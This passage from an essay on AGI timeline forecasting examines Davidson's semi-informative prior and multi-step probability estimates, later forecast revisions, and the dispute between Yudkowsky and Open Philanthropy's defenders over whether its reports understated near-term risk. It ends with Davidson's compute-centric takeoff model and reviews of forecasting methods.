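| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| War does not stop it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not stop it | 90% |
| Depressions do not stop it | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

Davidson's definition doesn't require robots or massive production. Leaving out those two steps raises the product to 1.4%, and keeping only the first three steps, which are the closest to his definition, raises it to 3.8%. The stricter definition therefore lowers the estimate by a factor of between three and ten.

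Most of the rest depends on the 16%, which is based on the assumption that a human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second. Davidson used Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵, which would make the cost step far easier and raise the whole product several-fold. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also concede that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to produce a low number. They reply that they conditioned each step on the earlier ones, and that the steps are general enough to cover the different routes to AGI.

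The limit on belief movement constrains their 0.4% estimate more than any other in the table. Someone who starts at 0.4% has at most a 4% chance of ever reaching 10%, and at most a 0.8% chance of reaching 50%.

Some recent forecasts have moved both earlier and later, as a rational forecaster's should over time. Lifland's median went from 2032 in December 2024 to 2031 in April 2025, then to 2033 in July. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raises the probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%. During 2025, its author had moved his median for that milestone later, from about the start of 2032 to about the start of 2034. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that METR's time horizon, a main input to the project's forecasts, was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months.

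Developers have also started planning for earlier dates, often without giving a probability. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) calls it plausible that developers will build powerful AI by 2030, meaning AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. A safety team has good reason to prepare for a date it thinks unlikely, so "plausible" could mean 10% as well as 50%.

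Over the longer run, nearly all the published dates have moved earlier. Sarma and colleagues think this agreement between independent methods strengthens the evidence, but the methods are less independent than that implies, because survey respondents, Metaculus users and compute modelers all saw the same systems appear. Davidson's 8% by 2036 was already low among his colleagues in 2021. Cotra had given transformative AI a 15% chance by 2036, and Karnofsky wrote that he would struggle to understand anyone who gave it less than 10%. Since then, Cotra, Karnofsky, Lifland and Metaculus users have all published forecasts that imply a chance by 2036 at least four times Davidson's, though for differently defined events.

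### The dispute over Open Philanthropy's views

A forecast can also do harm before anyone can score it, if it persuades people to relax. Yudkowsky accused Open Philanthropy of doing this kind of harm. He believed that the organisation and its allies at Oxford held badly mistaken views on AI, and that "these invalidly arrived-at beliefs were in control of funding". His main example was Cotra's 2020 report, whose median forecast was thirty years away. He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that her report and one by Carlsmith, which put the existential risk from AI at about 5%, represented the organisation's outlook.

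Yudkowsky did not accept the shorter end of the range as a defence. He considered Open Philanthropy's public statement that AGI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2036 one of the main ways it did damage. He compared it to a passenger in an expensive suit on a sinking ship announcing a 10% chance that the ship will take on enough water to sink as early as next week, while someone else directs people to the lifeboats. Yudkowsky didn't mention Davidson's 8% forecast, but it is nearly the same, so his criticism also applies to it.

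The defenders disagreed with him less about the beliefs than about their effects. One, who had worked at a research centre funded by Open Philanthropy, accepted that "~30 year median timelines" described Open Philanthropy around 2020, but wrote that he did not think it "had a goal of 'promoting' those beliefs". He recalled asking one of its staff for a view and being refused, because the staff member did not want grant recipients to adapt to it. He remembered only Cotra's report as having a thirty-year median. Davidson's prior implied a much longer wait, and Davidson's later work a much shorter one.

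Another defender argued that Open Philanthropy had directed most of its AI safety money at scenarios where AI arrives soon, because people can do more about those. He cited Karnofsky's 2016 statement that the cause would have had lower priority if the chance of transformative AI within twenty years were 10% or less. Karnofsky wrote that a 10% to 50% chance by 2036 "felt like plenty to motivate urgent action", and that he had repeatedly asked what the organisation should do if it had only ten, five or three years. He said he knew of very few people who had made equally specific forecasts that were more accurate, though he credited Kokotajlo with being closer to the truth in one of their exchanges.

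On the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Contradict my take*, a participant described the reports as "earnest attempts by people at OP to figure out what was legit". Yudkowsky agreed that they were earnest, but wrote that there are higher things to aspire to than "earnest error". He thought that keeping one's forecasts free from the influence of funders and friends is a hard problem, and that Open Philanthropy had not treated it as one.

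Several recollections support the claim that people around Open Philanthropy expected AI sooner than its reports forecast. One participant remembered that in a private talk in 2018, advisers close to the organisation took short timelines seriously but asked for confidentiality. They feared others would conclude that AI was important but not that it was dangerous. A former researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute reported a 2017 exercise there in which eight people drew their probability curves for AGI. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034 (three people), 2035, 2054 and 2079.

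These recollections support the defenders' account of what staff believed, but they also support Yudkowsky's criticism. If insiders expected AI sooner and kept quiet, readers who had only the reports got a more relaxed picture than the insiders had. The defender who had worked at the funded centre agreed that some communities deferred a great deal to Open Philanthropy, though he put this down more to its reputation for good thinking than to its money. Nobody in the discussion offered evidence of how much the reports had changed readers' forecasts.

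The case that Davidson's prior in particular anchored Open Philanthropy is weak. Karnofsky had published his figure of more than 10% by 2036 five years before the prior came out, and the prior was only one of several kinds of evidence he summarized in *AI Timelines*. In 2021 he gave transformative AI a 50% chance by 2060 and a two-thirds chance by 2100, far above the 13% and 20% that the prior gives AGI. The prior may still have made "at least 10%" look moderate, or even bold.

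One critic of funders' forecasts did suspect that they gave the prior far too much weight. He argued that they should discard it because it had failed to predict AI reaching the level of the Turing test, an ambitious goal of the same kind as AGI. Davidson's central figures would have given such a goal only about a 4% chance between 2021 and 2025. But the critic chose this goal after AI had come close to it. The calendar-year rule gives any one comparable goal a 1.4% chance over those five years, so if there were ten such goals, the chance of reaching at least one would be about 13%. The missed prediction is therefore evidence against the prior, but much weaker evidence than the 4% suggests.

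Yudkowsky's own implied forecasts can be judged the same way. In 2017 he made an even-odds bet, which he described as not very serious, that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030. In December 2022 he wrote that children conceived then "may have a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. One participant read these as a median of 2028 to 2030 and compared them with Cotra's 2050, allowing a few extra years for the more powerful AI that Yudkowsky had in mind. By that comparison, Cotra's forecast is closer if such AI arrives after about 2037. Yudkowsky answered that he had actually told Cotra that neither of them knew, and that saying "I don't know" is better than saying a lot of wrong things.

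### Davidson's later work and the academic reviews

By December 2021, nine months after publishing the prior, Davidson had a spreadsheet version of a very different model, according to someone who helped to build the finished one. Open Philanthropy published the finished model in January 2023 as "What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds". The organisation probably did not wait for short timelines to become respectable, although the report came out two months after ChatGPT. The spreadsheet already existed in 2021, and the same contributor says that the report was essentially finished before ChatGPT's release.

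The 2023 model starts with the training compute AGI would need with 2020 algorithms, then simulates how spending, better chips and better algorithms close the gap. As AI becomes able to do more cognitive tasks, it also speeds up the research that improves chips and algorithms, so progress accelerates before AGI exists. Davidson mainly asked how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them, and his median estimate was about three years.

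Compute matters much more here than in the prior, where the compute rules end up with 28% of the weight. His central estimate of the training compute AGI would need was about 10³⁶ FLOP, roughly twelve orders of magnitude more than GPT-3 used. In 2021 his exchange-rate rule had given only a 21% chance that AGI would need that little. Kokotajlo preferred 3 × 10²⁹, more than six orders of magnitude lower, so the two still disagreed about how to spread probability over compute. The model also counts AI's contribution to AI research, which the prior leaves out. A defender of Open Philanthropy in the 2025 discussion considered this omission the main reason Cotra's dates had been too late.

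The organisation's list of key writings on AI begins its section on timelines with reports by Cotra (2020) and Davidson (2023). A reader who started there would see two models built around compute before any outside view.

In replies to readers soon after the prior came out, Davidson defended the low first-trial probability but accepted that knowing AGI had not arrived might have made his favoured range too conservative. One reader suggested that the optimism of the Dartmouth researchers justified a value close to Laplace's one half. Davidson rejected this, though he thought their optimism was some reason for a higher value.

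Open Philanthropy had also sent a draft to academic reviewers. The economist Robin Hanson opened his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by writing that in an ideal mathematical paper, the abstract and introduction state the assumptions, so a reader who trusts the mathematics can skip the rest. In other papers, he wrote, the reader has to dig for key assumptions scattered throughout the text. The criticism fits the published version in places. Davidson's introduction states the 8% and the general method, but the weights needed to understand why the evolutionary rule contributes more than a third of the 8% are in an appendix.

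### How reviews of forecasting methods rate the approach

The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues gives little space to methods like Davidson's. Its methods chapter has sections on expert surveys, crowd forecasts, compute-based models, trend extrapolation and market signals, but none on priors from comparable technologies. Language models drafted most of the text, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it, so its omissions may be weaker evidence of expert opinion than those of an ordinary review. The review's main criticism is that no forecast of AGI has yet come due, so nobody can check how well any method is calibrated. Davidson's reference classes partly answer this because they rest on the record of other technologies, which people can check. But that record tests the method only on those technologies, and nobody knows how closely AGI resembles them.

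In the 2025 discussion, the defender who had worked at the funded centre gave a more direct rating, calling compute-based forecasting the worst method apart from all the others. He regarded priors from reference classes as basic background, comparable to the observation that humans can do science at all, and thought a good compute-based argument should shift a person's estimate further. Davidson intended a similar role for these priors. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky similarly defended Cotra's much more detailed report as a way to set limits on AI timelines, though he agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard.

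Sarma and colleagues advise planners to use AGI forecasts to choose scenarios worth preparing for, rather than argue over exact probabilities. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on how likely it is. Under this approach, the difference between Davidson's 8% and the 9% to 12% that his formula gives with the actual compute hardly matters, and Karnofsky would have acted on either figure. A forecast of 50% would matter, because it would change how much of a budget should go to work that produces results within a few years.

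They also recommend deciding in advance which events should make people revise a long forecast. Their examples are AI systems completing software projects that last several weeks on their own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. Davidson's isolated forecaster would not know about either event, so anyone who uses the prior in this way has to add the evidence about capabilities.
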